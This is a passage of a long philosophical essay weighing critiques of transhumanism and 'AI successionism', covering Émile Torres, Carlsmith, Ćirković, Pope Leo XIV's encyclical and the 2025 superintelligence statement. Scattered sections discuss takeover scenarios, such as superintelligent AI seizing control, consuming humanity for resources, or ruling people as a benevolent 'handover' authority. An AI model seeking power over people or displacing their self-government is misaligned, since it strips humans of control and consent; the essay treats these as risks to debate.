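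This answers the most troubling part of deep atheism, because people no longer need to share someone's values exactly to live beside them. A reader of *An even deeper atheism* similarly argued that although every new person has slightly different values and reduces everyone else's share of power, we wouldn't necessarily be better off with 800 million people than with 8 billion.

Carlsmith would extend this tolerance to AIs. If people already shared the world with intelligent AIs whose interests mattered morally, he thinks those AIs should probably have a say in any procedure like coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky limited to humans. He would exclude AIs that wanted to murder people or torture digital minds. This position is close to Hanson's, since Hanson expects AIs much like the paperclip lovers. They disagree mainly about whether real AIs would keep obeying the law once nobody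 could force them to.

Liberal restraint needs other support when the stronger party doesn't value it. A reader of *The technology of liberalism* argues that a decent world depends on the ability to fight being widespread. In this view, democracy became possible when it was easy to teach a peasant to shoot a knight. AI could reverse that if a few systems, or a few people who controlled them, no longer needed to fear anyone else. Carlsmith thinks humans and AIs may have roughly comparable power for a period, during which both would gain from a fair agreement. But he accepts that if AIs later held nearly all the power and were indifferent to us, we could expect them to treat us badly.

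Liberal rules also don't guarantee that the future will be worth having. Carlsmith warns that more efficient competitors could crowd out conscious beings without anyone breaking a law, as in Bostrom's whimper. He thinks that people who care about love, joy and beauty therefore need enough power to preserve them. That power involves some of the control that made him uneasy, and he doesn't say how much of the future these people may claim.

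## Émile Torres's charge that transhumanists threaten humanity too

Carlsmith asks how much power people who care about love and joy need for those things to survive. Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies human extinction, thinks many of the people seeking power over the future care too little about human beings. Simondon's old charge of humanism was aimed at people who defended humanity against its own machines. Torres makes the reverse charge, accusing much of the AI risk field of working towards a world where humans are not needed.

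In "The Media Is Failing Us", Torres recalls being an active member of the movement from 2009 to 2019 and cites a 2023 survey ranking Torres sixth among the most prolific writers on existential risk.

### Seven ideologies and their ancestry

In 2024 Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru published a paper in the journal *First Monday* on why companies want artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which is AI that can do almost any intellectual work people can. In the paper, which Gebru's research institute, DAIR, introduces on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres trace the goal to seven overlapping movements. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism (its libertarian Californian form), singularitarianism (the wish to bring about superintelligence), cosmism (the hope of spreading minds through space), Rationalism (the community around Yudkowsky's essays), Effective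 Altruism (the effort to do as much good as possible with one's money and time) and longtermism.

In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, Gebru and Torres argue that engineers can test an AI built for one job, but that nobody can properly test a system as undefined as AGI for safety. Yudkowsky could accept most of that. They also argue that the ideals behind AGI grew out of twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that attitudes such as racism and contempt for disabled people came with them.

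The historical argument draws on Julian Huxley, who gave transhumanism its name and was also president of the British Eugenics Society. Globaia, an organisation that has summarised the paper, describes transhumanism as a "second wave" of eugenics. This history proves little by itself, because several founders of modern statistics were eugenicists too, and people don't reject the correlation coefficient for that reason. Someone who takes a drug to live longer forces nothing on anyone else, whereas eugenicists got governments to sterilise people by force, and in Nazi Germany the eugenic programme went on to the mass killing of disabled people.

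The comparison fits better where transhumanists rank some lives above others. According to Torres, Yudkowsky has likened keeping biological humans in a posthuman world to deliberately having a disabled child. Anyone who thinks this way revives the idea that some kinds of people ought not to be born, even if they would never force it on anybody.

In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025), Torres argues that transhumanists are more radical than the old eugenicists because they want a new species to dominate all humans, not just some groups of humans to dominate others. Torres uses "digital eugenics" for plans to give up biology altogether, and has applied the phrase to the paper in which Lavazza and Vilaça propose artificial successors. In *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments* (2026), Vilaça protests that he and Lavazza never suggested doing away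 with biology. He is defending his own work, but he is right, since they would build successors only if humanity were already doomed.

Vilaça also accuses Torres of the fallacy of composition, treating what is true of some members of a group as true of the whole group. This is a fair complaint about the TESCREAL bundle. Yudkowsky wants to halt the development of superintelligence, Bostrom wants to reach it quickly and then pause, and Hanson thinks the danger is exaggerated. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative at all. The label is somewhat useful to outsiders, because someone who has never heard of transhumanism will miss much of what Yudkowsky takes for granted. But it can't explain much about who builds superintelligence, because it covers people on every side of the argument about building it.

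### First posthumans, then no humans

Torres gives the central argument most briefly in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026). Torres argues that Silicon Valley has a two-step agenda, first to create or become a posthuman species and then to have the posthumans replace humanity. Torres calls support for both steps the "replacement view" and support for posthumans and humans living side by side the "coexistence view". Transhumanists who promise everyone a free choice about becoming posthuman are committed to coexistence, because some people will choose to stay as they are.

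Torres thinks humans and posthumans would not coexist for long. Once posthumans ran the world, ordinary humans would no longer matter to its science, economy or politics. They would still take up land and energy that the posthumans could use for purposes they considered better. Torres asks why anyone would expect the posthumans to put up with this for more than a moment.

The posthumans might also decide that removing humans was the kind thing to do. Torres quotes Yudkowsky wondering aloud whether humans are "kind of too sad in some ways" to keep around. Yudkowsky was raising a question, not proposing a plan, and he is campaigning against the machines most likely to remove humans. Still, an unmodified human living among posthumans would not want them to consider the question.

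Torres calls this whole outlook "pro-extinctionist", but the word blurs the difference between wanting humanity to end and wanting something that would end it. In a peer-reviewed article, *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025), Torres defines pro-extinctionists more strictly, as people who believe it would be better for humanity to be extinct than to go on existing. Someone who hopes for coexistence doesn't believe this, even if the hope is foolish. So the two-step argument, if it works, shows that most transhumanists are reckless, not that they want humanity to end.

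The charge also depends on what counts as humanity. If everyone alive chose to become posthuman and the change worked as promised, *Homo sapiens* would disappear without anyone dying. Torres notes that some views are pro-extinctionist only if "humanity" is defined narrowly, and transhumanists nearly always define it broadly enough to include their posthuman descendants.

The 2025 article makes this case harder for Torres. It distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. People with "further-loss" views think both can be bad. Derek Parfit, for example, held that the difference between losing 99% of humanity and losing all of it is far greater than the difference between peace and losing 99%, because only total extinction removes everything people might have gone on to do. People with "equivalence" views think extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early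 deaths it involves. Torres has an equivalence view, and accepts that extinction would not be bad at all if everyone freely decided not to have children.

Bostrom therefore thinks human extinction would be much worse than Torres does, even though Torres accuses him of endangering humanity. Most of what Bostrom would mourn, though, is posthuman. Torres also can't object to the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* as such, so the complaint has to be that people would die or be pushed aside against their will. A transhumanist who insisted on consent could agree.

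### Uploads and the word "successionism"

Torres published the objection to the term "AI successionism" in October 2026, after the statistician Olle Häggström had written a Substack essay about it and Samuel had used it in Vox. Samuel uses it for people who want to hand the world to AI built from scratch. Torres fears readers will think this is the only group in Silicon Valley whose plans would end the human species. Other groups want aligned AI so that they can merge with it, upload themselves and spread through space, and many of their members strongly object to being replaced by a machine that was never human.

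One of Torres's examples is Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (2026) quotes a 2017 blog post in which Altman wrote that humanity could either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and fade away, or work out how to merge with the machines. He had also signed up with the company Nectome to have his brain preserved for uploading. In May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. Torres finds this hard to reconcile with the earlier statements, but an advocate of merging could sincerely say both.

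Dario Amodei of Anthropic is a weaker example. In the passages Torres quotes, Amodei writes that AI might greatly lengthen human life and that uploads might one day help humanity transcend its physical limits, though he adds that uploads carry risks. These are mostly statements about what may become possible. Torres infers that transcendence is the ultimate goal, and says Amodei would probably never publicly admit to thinking the biological species should die out. But no transhumanist could rebut the charge if silence counted as agreement.

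Torres doesn't always keep the groups apart either. The introduction to an interview, *Tech Capitalists Don’t Care About Humans. Literally* (2025), lists the investor Peter Thiel among those who welcome the replacement of humans by digital posthumans. A few months earlier, Torres had reported that Thiel wants to have an immortal body rather than become a computer program. When the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked Thiel whether the human race should survive, Thiel did hesitate for a long time before saying yes.

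The objection to the word is right in one respect, since someone worried about unmodified humans should ask the same questions about an uploaded billionaire as about a machine. But for those who would merge, merging is very different from being replaced, because they expect to wake up inside the computer.

Torres doubts that people would survive being uploaded. If an uploaded mind could be copied, one copy might die while the other lived. A single person can't be both alive and dead, so Torres concludes that an upload is not the person who was uploaded. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci calls uploading a very sophisticated and probably very expensive form of suicide. The duplication argument shows that two copies can't both be the original person, but it doesn't settle whether a single upload would be. If Torres is right, merging is a kind of succession in which people don't realise they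 are being replaced.

Torres also predicts that the rich would reserve uploading for themselves, since somebody has to own the computers. This is not certain, because phones and vaccines eventually reached billions of people who were not rich. But uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, so even a short head start might be enough for one uploaded mind to overtake everybody else. Bostrom's 2002 paper listed this danger among his "shrieks".

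### Bacteria survived, but Neanderthals did not

Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade who edited a book on global catastrophes with Bostrom, disputes the argument that posthumans would mean human extinction. In *The penalty of Adams*, Ćirković (2026) reviews two books that attack transhumanism from different directions.

Adam Kirsch's *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023) pairs transhumanists with people who want humans to disappear for the planet's sake, such as the philosopher Patricia MacCormack, who calls for everyone to stop reproducing. Kirsch thinks both groups believe that the human era is nearly over and that we should welcome its end. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books found the pairing strained in places. He or she pointed out that transhumanism has roots in humanism, and that transhumanists like to quote the Renaissance writer Pico della Mirandola, whose God tells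 man to fashion himself into whatever shape he prefers. On that view, humans have no fixed essence. The reviewer still thought that transhumanists have an impoverished idea of human life.

Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* (2025) is about technology billionaires and their hopes for AI and space. Becker argues that humanity's greatest problems are social and need social solutions. He thinks people would be better off staying on Earth than moving to a base on Mars, even if an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs were on its way, because everyone there would die without supplies from Earth. Ćirković answers that settlers would depend on Earth only at first. He also accuses Becker of contradicting himself by calling superintelligence a fantasy while demanding laws to stop companies from building it. The two positions are consistent, because attempts at the impossible can still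 do damage, which is why governments regulate quack cures.

Ćirković argues mainly from biology that new forms of life need not extinguish old ones. Bacteria still exist two billion years after more complex cells evolved, and the change gave them new places to live. Sexual reproduction did not eliminate all asexual species. Mammals spread across the world, and birds flourished beside them. Ćirković adds that most actual transhumanists do not regard human extinction as necessary, unavoidable or desirable, though he cites no survey.

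His examples refute the claim that new forms always eliminate old ones, but they are a poor guide to what would happen to humans. They compare enormous groups, which can thrive while most of the species in them die out, whereas humanity is a single species. Its nearest relatives, the Neanderthals, vanished after modern humans spread into their territory. Some of their genes survive in people living today, which an advocate of merging might find encouraging even though the Neanderthals themselves did not survive.

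It matters more whether the newcomers need the same things we do. In the 1930s the Soviet biologist Georgy Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, in the same tubes on the same food, and one drove the other to extinction. When he paired the loser with a third species that fed in a different part of the tube, both survived. Bacteria coexist with us partly because they can live on things we can't use, often inside us.

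Posthumans who lived as software would want energy and materials, but not wheat or drinking water. The Earth intercepts roughly one part in two billion of the sun's light. If posthumans surrounded the sun with solar collectors, as Torres says they hope to, leaving the Earth its share would mean giving up the equivalent of $50 out of $100 billion. Materials are a bigger problem. The Earth contains about half the mass of the four inner planets, so anyone who wanted to build quickly and close to the sun would give up a lot of material by leaving it alone. The temptation to use the Earth would be strongest early on, before posthumans could easily fetch material from further away.

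So posthumans who cared even a little about humans could spare them without giving up much, but indifferent posthumans would have a reason not to. Torres assumes indifference when asking why posthumans would keep us around. But the first posthumans would once have been human, with parents and friends who remained human. Those ties might last a few generations. After that, unmodified humans would need firmer protection, such as laws that posthumans could not easily change. Ćirković doesn't say what would provide that protection.

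Torres's reasoning here closely resembles an argument that Torres distrusts. In the 2025 article, Torres describes a superintelligence that kills everyone and uses their atoms for its own ends, but is "quite skeptical" of people who predict this. If competition for resources would lead posthumans to crowd out the humans they are related to, it is at least as likely to lead a misaligned machine with no such kinship to do the same. Torres can still doubt that anyone will build such a machine soon, but the same doubt would apply to posthumans.

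In December 2026 Torres added a warning about laws that might protect AI at people's expense. *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics* argues that utilitarians at AI companies may persuade governments to give AI systems moral standing, which would provide an excuse for putting human needs second. Torres mentions an employee of Elon Musk's company xAI who wrote that if a worthy successor killed everyone for their atoms, people should "accept that fate". Musk fired him. Utilitarian calculations can lead to the employee's conclusion, as Shiller's argument showed. But if some AI systems can suffer, concern for their suffering is more than a pretext. Someone who refused to count that suffering because it might be inconvenient to humans would be open to the humanism charge in its original form.

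### Did transhumanists turn to safety to sell the technology?

Mollie Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, accuses the effective altruism movement of something closer to deception, calling it a "Trojan horse for transhumanism" (Gleiberman 2023, *Effective Altruism*). In the 1980s and 1990s, most transhumanists were libertarians who praised technology without reservation, and outsiders considered them cranks. Gleiberman argues that they won respectability by presenting the same goals as a humanitarian project, first to save lives and later to prevent extinction, while still promoting the technologies they warned about.

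The best evidence for this is a 2002 strategy paper by James Hughes, a colleague of Bostrom's in organised transhumanism. Hughes advised transhumanists to give up their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and support government action to make the new technologies safe and fairly distributed, so that they could more easily win public and political support. In the same year, Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute was asking for donations, arguing that hastening the Singularity would do more good per dollar than anything else it knew of. The institute later sold the "Singularity" brand as AI safety became mainstream and separated from transhumanism, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*.

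So some transhumanists did think about their image, and the change of vocabulary helped them, but that doesn't mean their concern with safety was insincere. Bostrom's catalogue of existential disasters also came out in 2002, probably too early for him to have been following Hughes's advice. Hughes also recommended that transhumanists promise safe and fair technology, and warning people that the technology might kill everyone is unlikely to reassure them.

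Gleiberman explains this by borrowing the idea of "inoculation", which means admitting a project's flaws in advance so that critics can do it less harm. Companies certainly do this. But if both praise and warnings promote a technology, we need another way to tell its promoters from its opponents, and the obvious one is to look at what they want done. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt, and campaigning to ban a product is not a way to sell it. Gleiberman's account fits people who warn about superintelligence and then found or invest in a company to build it.

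### Who helped to start DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, records that Thiel funded an annual AI conference hosted by Yudkowsky, and that Demis Hassabis met Thiel there and secured his backing for DeepMind. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) adds that Yudkowsky's ideas inspired one of DeepMind's co-founders, and that Thiel later discussed the company's progress with Altman.

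Altman has confirmed much of this. He wrote on Twitter in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funded and had played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. In 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He told an interviewer that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that there would be "great companies" in the meantime. OpenAI's launch announcement named Thiel among its donors.

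Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. According to the company's announcement that year, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led its first large funding round, which raised $124 million. Timelines Wiki lists Tallinn and Thiel as key funders of early AI safety, when the field was closely tied to transhumanism.

Torres goes further and claims that every major company in the race emerged directly from the TESCREAL movement and was originally meant to bring about a posthuman utopia rather than make a profit. There is a good deal of truth in this for DeepMind and OpenAI, whose leaders still use the movement's vocabulary. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes Hassabis saying that humanity is in the "foothills of the singularity", and Altman saying that we are now in it and that he has been waiting for this his whole life.

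But the claim does not fit Meta or the large Chinese developers, and a list of investors does not show why each of them invested. It is also unclear how much later the race would have begun without these people. The neural networks that made it possible came largely from academic researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton, and companies would have noticed the networks' value sooner or later.

This history is most embarrassing for the people who feared AI. Yudkowsky's warnings helped convince ambitious men that superintelligence was possible and that whoever built it would shape the future, and some of them concluded that they should be the ones to build it.

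### What the founders' motives change

Whether superintelligence would kill people depends on how developers train it, what goals it ends up with and whether anyone could stop it, not on what the founders believed. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A sceptic may discount the signatures of Altman, Hassabis and Amodei as advertising, but Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed. They are two of the most cited researchers in the field, and neither came to it through transhumanism.

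Motives do affect how much weight agreement deserves, though. If a hundred people believe AI is dangerous because they read the same essays and went to the same conferences, their agreement is much weaker evidence than if they had each reached the belief independently.

They may also affect how much risk people accept. In Bostrom's simplest model, the highest acceptable risk rises with the number of extra years people expect superintelligence to bring. People who privately hope to live for centuries therefore have a reason to accept risks that most others would reject, and regulators ought to know this when such people call a risk acceptable.

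Torres's charge is strongest as a complaint about legitimacy, which doesn't require showing that posthumans would get rid of anyone. Torres quotes Altman as saying that if he weren't involved himself, he would be asking why these people get to decide what happens to him. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) describes an interview in which a member of Anthropic's safeguards team predicted that nearly everyone would become permanently unemployable. He agreed that people should be angry with him, and added, "We live in a bubble. I won't meet those people."

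Teslo also reports a Blue Rose Research poll of slightly more than 2,000 Americans, which found that they do not consider the futures Silicon Valley has in mind desirable. This gives some support to Torres's claim that nearly all of humanity opposes the project, but the poll covers only one country, and people can dislike a described utopia without wanting to forbid it.

Some transhumanists reply that a ban would also be a decision made for everyone else. In an open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker, Scott Alexander wrote that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would condemn people to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". He would rather give scientists time to solve alignment first. The outcome he fears is what Bostrom calls a crunch, and Torres is right that only someone who already wants a posthuman future will see the ban as a catastrophe on that scale. But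 Alexander is objecting to a permanent ban. A ban that later generations could lift would leave the choice to them, while a superintelligence in control of the planet might not. People who died before it was lifted, including some who would have liked to upload their minds, would still have had no say.

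## Pope Leo XIV's encyclical and concern about AI without transhumanism

Many people who never wanted a posthuman future now worry about AI. The most prominent is Pope Leo XIV, who opposes transhumanism. His first encyclical, a letter in which a pope sets out Catholic teaching, concerns "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". The Vatican published it on 25 May as *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). Because he defends human dignity against machines, Leo looks much more like the people Simondon complained about than Bostrom or Yudkowsky does.

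### What the encyclical accepts and rejects

Leo signed the letter on 15 May, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, on the treatment of industrial workers. Soon after his election in 2025, he told the cardinals that he had chosen his name mainly because of that document, and that the Church now faced another industrial revolution.

According to the National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Bioethical Insights in Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo describes AI as advanced data processing that imitates the human intellect but has no body, emotions, moral conscience or spiritual capacity. He also holds that transhumanist ambitions harm human dignity. The center defines transhumanism as an ideology of trying to get around humanity's biological and moral limits with technology.

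The word "moral" makes this definition unfair to some transhumanists. A moral limit could be a rule, such as the rule against killing, which Yudkowsky does not want to escape. It could also be a failing, such as cruelty, but Christians hope to overcome those too, through God's grace rather than technology. Their disagreement with these transhumanists is over which ways of changing the body are acceptable.

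In her Vox article, Sigal Samuel interprets humanism like Leo's as accepting technology that remedies problems such as disease but rejecting technology that augments the species. *Dignitas Personae*, a 2008 Vatican instruction on bioethics, makes a similar distinction. It accepts in principle gene therapy that treats a patient's disease, but rejects genetic engineering that aims to improve healthy people.

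The line is hard to draw in practice. A vaccine gives healthy people a resistance they were not born with, and few Catholics think it threatens their dignity. Ageing is a harder case, because a Catholic doctor who would treat heart disease in a patient of 60 has no obvious reason to refuse to treat Yudkowsky's sickly 120-year-old. Enough ordinary cures might give people much of the long life that transhumanists want, but they would not lead to uploading. Catholic doctrine holds that a person is body and soul together, so a program that talked exactly like a dead relative would not be that relative. Torres and Pigliucci also doubt that anyone could survive the transfer, for reasons unrelated to souls.

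### Does "remain human" mean going back?

Samuel quotes Leo as writing that "ours is the pressing duty to remain profoundly human". The word "remain" leaves Leo open to the charge of nostalgia, because it could imply that people are already as they should be and can only lose by changing.

Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum* passes the test that Mumford usually passed. Leo praised the old craft guilds and regretted that nothing had replaced them after their abolition. But he could say what had been good about them, which was that they protected workers, and he asked for new associations suited to his own age. He did not want to close the factories. Pope Francis was blunter in *Laudato si'* (2015), writing that nobody was suggesting a return to the Stone Age.

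So the Church appeals mainly to a standard that it believes holds at any time. On this view, each human being has a dignity that does not depend on circumstances or abilities. That standard condemns a Roman slave market as firmly as a modern sweatshop, and someone who applies it has no golden age to go back to. (Eden is a lost past if anything is, but the Church does not expect anybody to return there by giving up computers.)

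A timeless standard has a different weakness, because people keep changing their minds about what it requires. In 1452 Pope Nicholas V allowed the king of Portugal to enslave non-Christians, and the Church now condemns slavery without exception. Catholics usually describe such changes as a better understanding of the same truth. They may be right, but then they cannot rule out that a later pope will find some kinds of enhancement compatible with human dignity. They also have to tell better reasoning from mere drift, a difficulty Carlsmith raised about Aristotle.

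### A human essence, openly defended

The charge of humanism applies directly to the encyclical, and Leo would probably not object to it, since he thinks human beings have a special status that machines lack.

Samuel objects that "human" has never been a static category. Farming changed our diet, which reshaped our jaws, and algorithms are now reshaping our attention. This is a good objection to anyone who bases human worth on a fixed list of traits, but it applies less well to the Catholic view. The Church accepts that human bodies evolved, and it does not base dignity on traits like jaw shape or attention span. In its view, someone with advanced dementia has as much dignity as a Nobel laureate. That is an attractive feature of the doctrine, and Sutton, who calls intelligence an essential part of humanness, would find it hard to justify the same equality.

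The same feature makes it awkward to exclude machines by listing what they lack. A newborn baby has no working moral conscience but has full dignity, so the lack of a conscience can't be what disqualifies a machine. The Catholic answer is that the baby belongs to a kind of being that God made in his image. This is an essence, but like Heidegger's, it consists in a relation, here to God, rather than a set of abilities. Readers who don't believe in God have no reason to accept this answer.

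Even believers might hesitate to deny souls to every possible machine. In 1950, Alan Turing answered the theological objection to thinking machines by arguing that it limits God's power, since God could presumably give a soul to an elephant or a machine if he saw fit. He added that people who built such machines would be usurping God's role no more than parents do when they have children. A Catholic can reasonably reply that there is no sign God has given a soul to any present system, but this is a weaker claim than saying that no machine could ever have one.

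The other part of the humanism charge, that only human interests count, fits Catholic teaching less well. Francis wrote in *Laudato si'* that the Bible leaves no room for a tyrannical attitude to other creatures. If a future machine could suffer, Catholics could apply the same principle by treating it kindly, without conceding that it was a person. The difficulty would be noticing the suffering, since anyone who is certain that machines have no emotions is unlikely to look for evidence that they do.

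### One sentence with many signatories

Seven months before the encyclical came out, a much more mixed group took a public position on AI by signing a statement on superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published the statement on 22 October 2025. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also named Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, among the signatories. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) describes a list that runs from Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, to a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The signatories also include the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and Paolo Benanti, a friar who advises the pope on AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*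 reported over 50,000 signatures by November.

The one-sentence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will proceed safely and controllably, and there is "strong public buy-in". Its preamble, quoted in Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development*, lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and lost dignity to human extinction. Someone could sign because of any one of these concerns without sharing the others.

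The signatories disagree about what the statement calls for. One, writing in Asia Times, describes it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, says it is not a ban "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Bengio wants science that would let people "safely advance toward superintelligence", but Moore considers superintelligent machines immoral and "completely unnecessary".

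The nostalgia charge mostly fails against this group because many of them are asking for more AI. Moore wants people to develop tools for curing diseases rapidly, and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt says much the same. They reject only superintelligence, which no one has built yet. Their claim that it is unnecessary needs more support, though. If specialised tools fail to cure ageing, Bostrom would say that the people who die in the meantime needed superintelligence.

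The institute also commissioned a poll, in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Tegmark, the institute's president, claimed from this that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That overstates the result, because someone can want more rules and still want their own country to develop it first. But 64% of Americans is far more people than have ever called themselves transhumanists. Technology enthusiasts who fear AI, like many of the field's founders, are therefore no longer the majority of people worried about it.

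The enthusiasts are still involved too. According to a Reuters report carried by WDEZ, Musk and Jaan Tallinn were early supporters of the Future of Life Institute, and Bannon's signature reflects a growing unease about AI on the populist right. Evangelicals and populists thus joined a campaign whose organisers got started partly with Silicon Valley money. In March 2026 the institute followed the statement with a Pro-Human AI Declaration, which focuses less on safety and more on dignity, liberty and the replacement of people.

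### Geoffrey Miller's case to national conservatives

In September 2025 Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor who has followed AI for 35 years, argued against superintelligence at the National Conservatism conference in Washington. The conference is for the intellectual wing of the American right and had about 1,200 registered attendees. Miller puts the chance that superintelligence would doom humanity well above 50%. But he has noticed that audiences seem oddly unmoved by extinction, so he spent most of the talk arguing that superintelligence would ruin education, work, marriage and religion even if everybody survived.

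The charge of nostalgia is easier to make against Miller than against the pope. He complains, for example, that husbands would no longer be breadwinners, but that is a loss only if they ought to be, and many American families already manage without it. His better argument is that relatives and neighbours stay loyal partly because they need one another's work, and that a welfare payment from an AI company would remove that need. He can explain why such ties are valuable without appealing to the past.

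Miller also compared AI systems to immigrants, saying they would take people's jobs and never assimilate, marry or become Christians or Jews. This is partiality towards a nation and its customs rather than speciesism, since he has a similar complaint about human immigrants. It gives outsiders no reason to care. Miller seems to have seen this problem, because he suggested persuading Xi Jinping that superintelligence would ruin everything the Han Chinese love.

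That suggestion matters to his plan for every country to stop. He argues that the United States and China are racing toward the same disaster and that neither would be tempted to cheat once both saw this. This is true if both governments expect the winner to die with the loser. A government that expected a 5% chance of disaster and a 95% chance of dominating the world might well cheat, and worries about marriage would not stop it.

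Miller told his audience to call superintelligence evil and its developers traitors, and he spoke of summoning demons. Heidegger would have disliked this, since he denied that there was any demonry of technology. But Miller does not oppose machines in general, and he advises a company that uses AI to help people find spouses.

### Humanism that allows people to change

Samuel wants a defence of humanity that does not depend on keeping people as they are. She quotes Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, who calls the older kind of defence "the naive version of humanism". In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) objects to describing AI as "superhuman" at all. She thinks AI tools are "dark inside", with no joy, pain or sense of their place in the world, and that calling them more than human teaches people to think of themselves as slow calculators.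 At a conference in 2023, Vallor asked Bengio how a machine without empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster.

Vallor is right that there is more to a person than problem-solving. But Bengio's warning doesn't depend on machines being better than people in her sense. A machine with no inner experience could still outthink people and take control of a power grid. Vallor herself thinks AI urgently needs governing. Her objection is stronger against successionists, because someone who calls a machine superhuman has already partly accepted their view that it ranks above us.

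Vallor's positive view is clearer in her book *The AI Mirror*, where she borrows an idea from the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, who thought that people have no ready-made nature and must continually make themselves. She wants people to be able to become something new, and worries that AI trained on records of what they have done will reflect their past back at them and make that harder.

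However, self-making sets no obvious limit on how people may change themselves, since a man who has his brain scanned into a computer is also making himself into something. Vallor's earlier work suggests judging such choices by virtues such as honesty, courage and care. That is sensible, but a posthuman could have all of those virtues, so her view may be close to a careful transhumanist's.

Samuel starts from an old Jewish teaching that each of us should carry two slips of paper, one saying "I am but dust and ashes" and the other "The world was created for me". She thinks successionists have forgotten the second slip. She argues that value is always value to someone, so it matters that "we're valuable to us".

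Samuel's argument works well against Verdon, who wants people to serve the universe's supposed drive towards greater intelligence. The universe is not someone, so nothing can be valuable to it. The argument works less well against Faggella, whose worthy successor would be conscious. A blissful machine would be someone, and its life would be valuable to it. The symposium guest who was content for humans to vanish is also one of "us". Samuel needs the further claim that neither the guest nor a being that doesn't exist yet may give away a world that belongs to everyone alive. This claim about consent would count against well-meaning plans as well as murderous ones.

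### Kept in comfort by a machine

Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, makes that complaint about the plans of people who want humanity to survive. Within three weeks of moving to San Francisco, she had met many people who considered rule by a benevolent AI a good outcome. One of them, who builds AI at a large laboratory, told her that he didn't prefer this outcome, but that it was better than everybody dying and he could see no other once superintelligence arrived. Under this plan, which people call "handover", humans would live in comfort but no longer decide where their civilisation was going.

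Teslo's main example is an essay by Scott Alexander, who writes that if people could build a godlike AI and be sure it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. She asks how anyone could be that sure, what democracy would mean in such a world, and when most of humanity would get to agree to it.

Alexander could answer that if people care about governing themselves, a fully aligned AI would know this and let them do so. But self-government that lasts only as long as a ruler allows it is not quite self-government. Political philosophers in the republican tradition give the example of a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes. The slave is still not free, because the master could change his mind. An AI might be far less likely to do so than any master, which would make the people under it safer but would not make them free.

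Teslo's complaint also applies to the single decision-maker that Bostrom wanted, and to Yudkowsky's AI, which would fade away only if humanity's extrapolated wishes required it. Catholics can't object to obeying a higher mind as such, since they believe in obeying God. They can object that a machine isn't God, which is what Miller meant when he called superintelligence a false god. They can also cite subsidiarity, a principle of Catholic social teaching that larger authorities should not take over what families and local groups can do for themselves, which would rule out most of what a godlike AI would be built to do.

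### What each of them can say to a successionist

Teslo admits that she has little to say to people who welcome humanity's extinction. She writes for parents, lovers and anyone else who still thinks something is worth preserving. This may be enough for most purposes, because successionists are rare.

If every person has a dignity that no rival can outweigh, as Catholics believe, it doesn't matter whether the machines would be happier, cleverer or more numerous, so there is no reason to make Shiller's comparison of future populations. This is a firm answer, but it will not persuade a successionist who rejects the premise, and the Catholic has no second argument that starts from the successionist's own beliefs.

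The transhumanist has the opposite problem. Yudkowsky can argue, on terms Faggella accepts, that the machines people are likely to build would extinguish consciousness. That might change Faggella's mind, but the argument depends on the facts. If someone did build an heir with a rich inner life and good values, Yudkowsky would be pleased to have it in the universe, and he would need another reason to keep humanity going alongside it. He could correctly say that people have a right to live and make their own choices, but believers in human dignity already make that argument.

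### The same halt for incompatible reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for cases where people agree on what to do but not on why. The 2025 statement is a good example. Someone like Yudkowsky can support a halt to protect the posthuman future he hopes for, while a Catholic can support it partly to prevent that future. A treaty needs only their support, so neither has to persuade the other.

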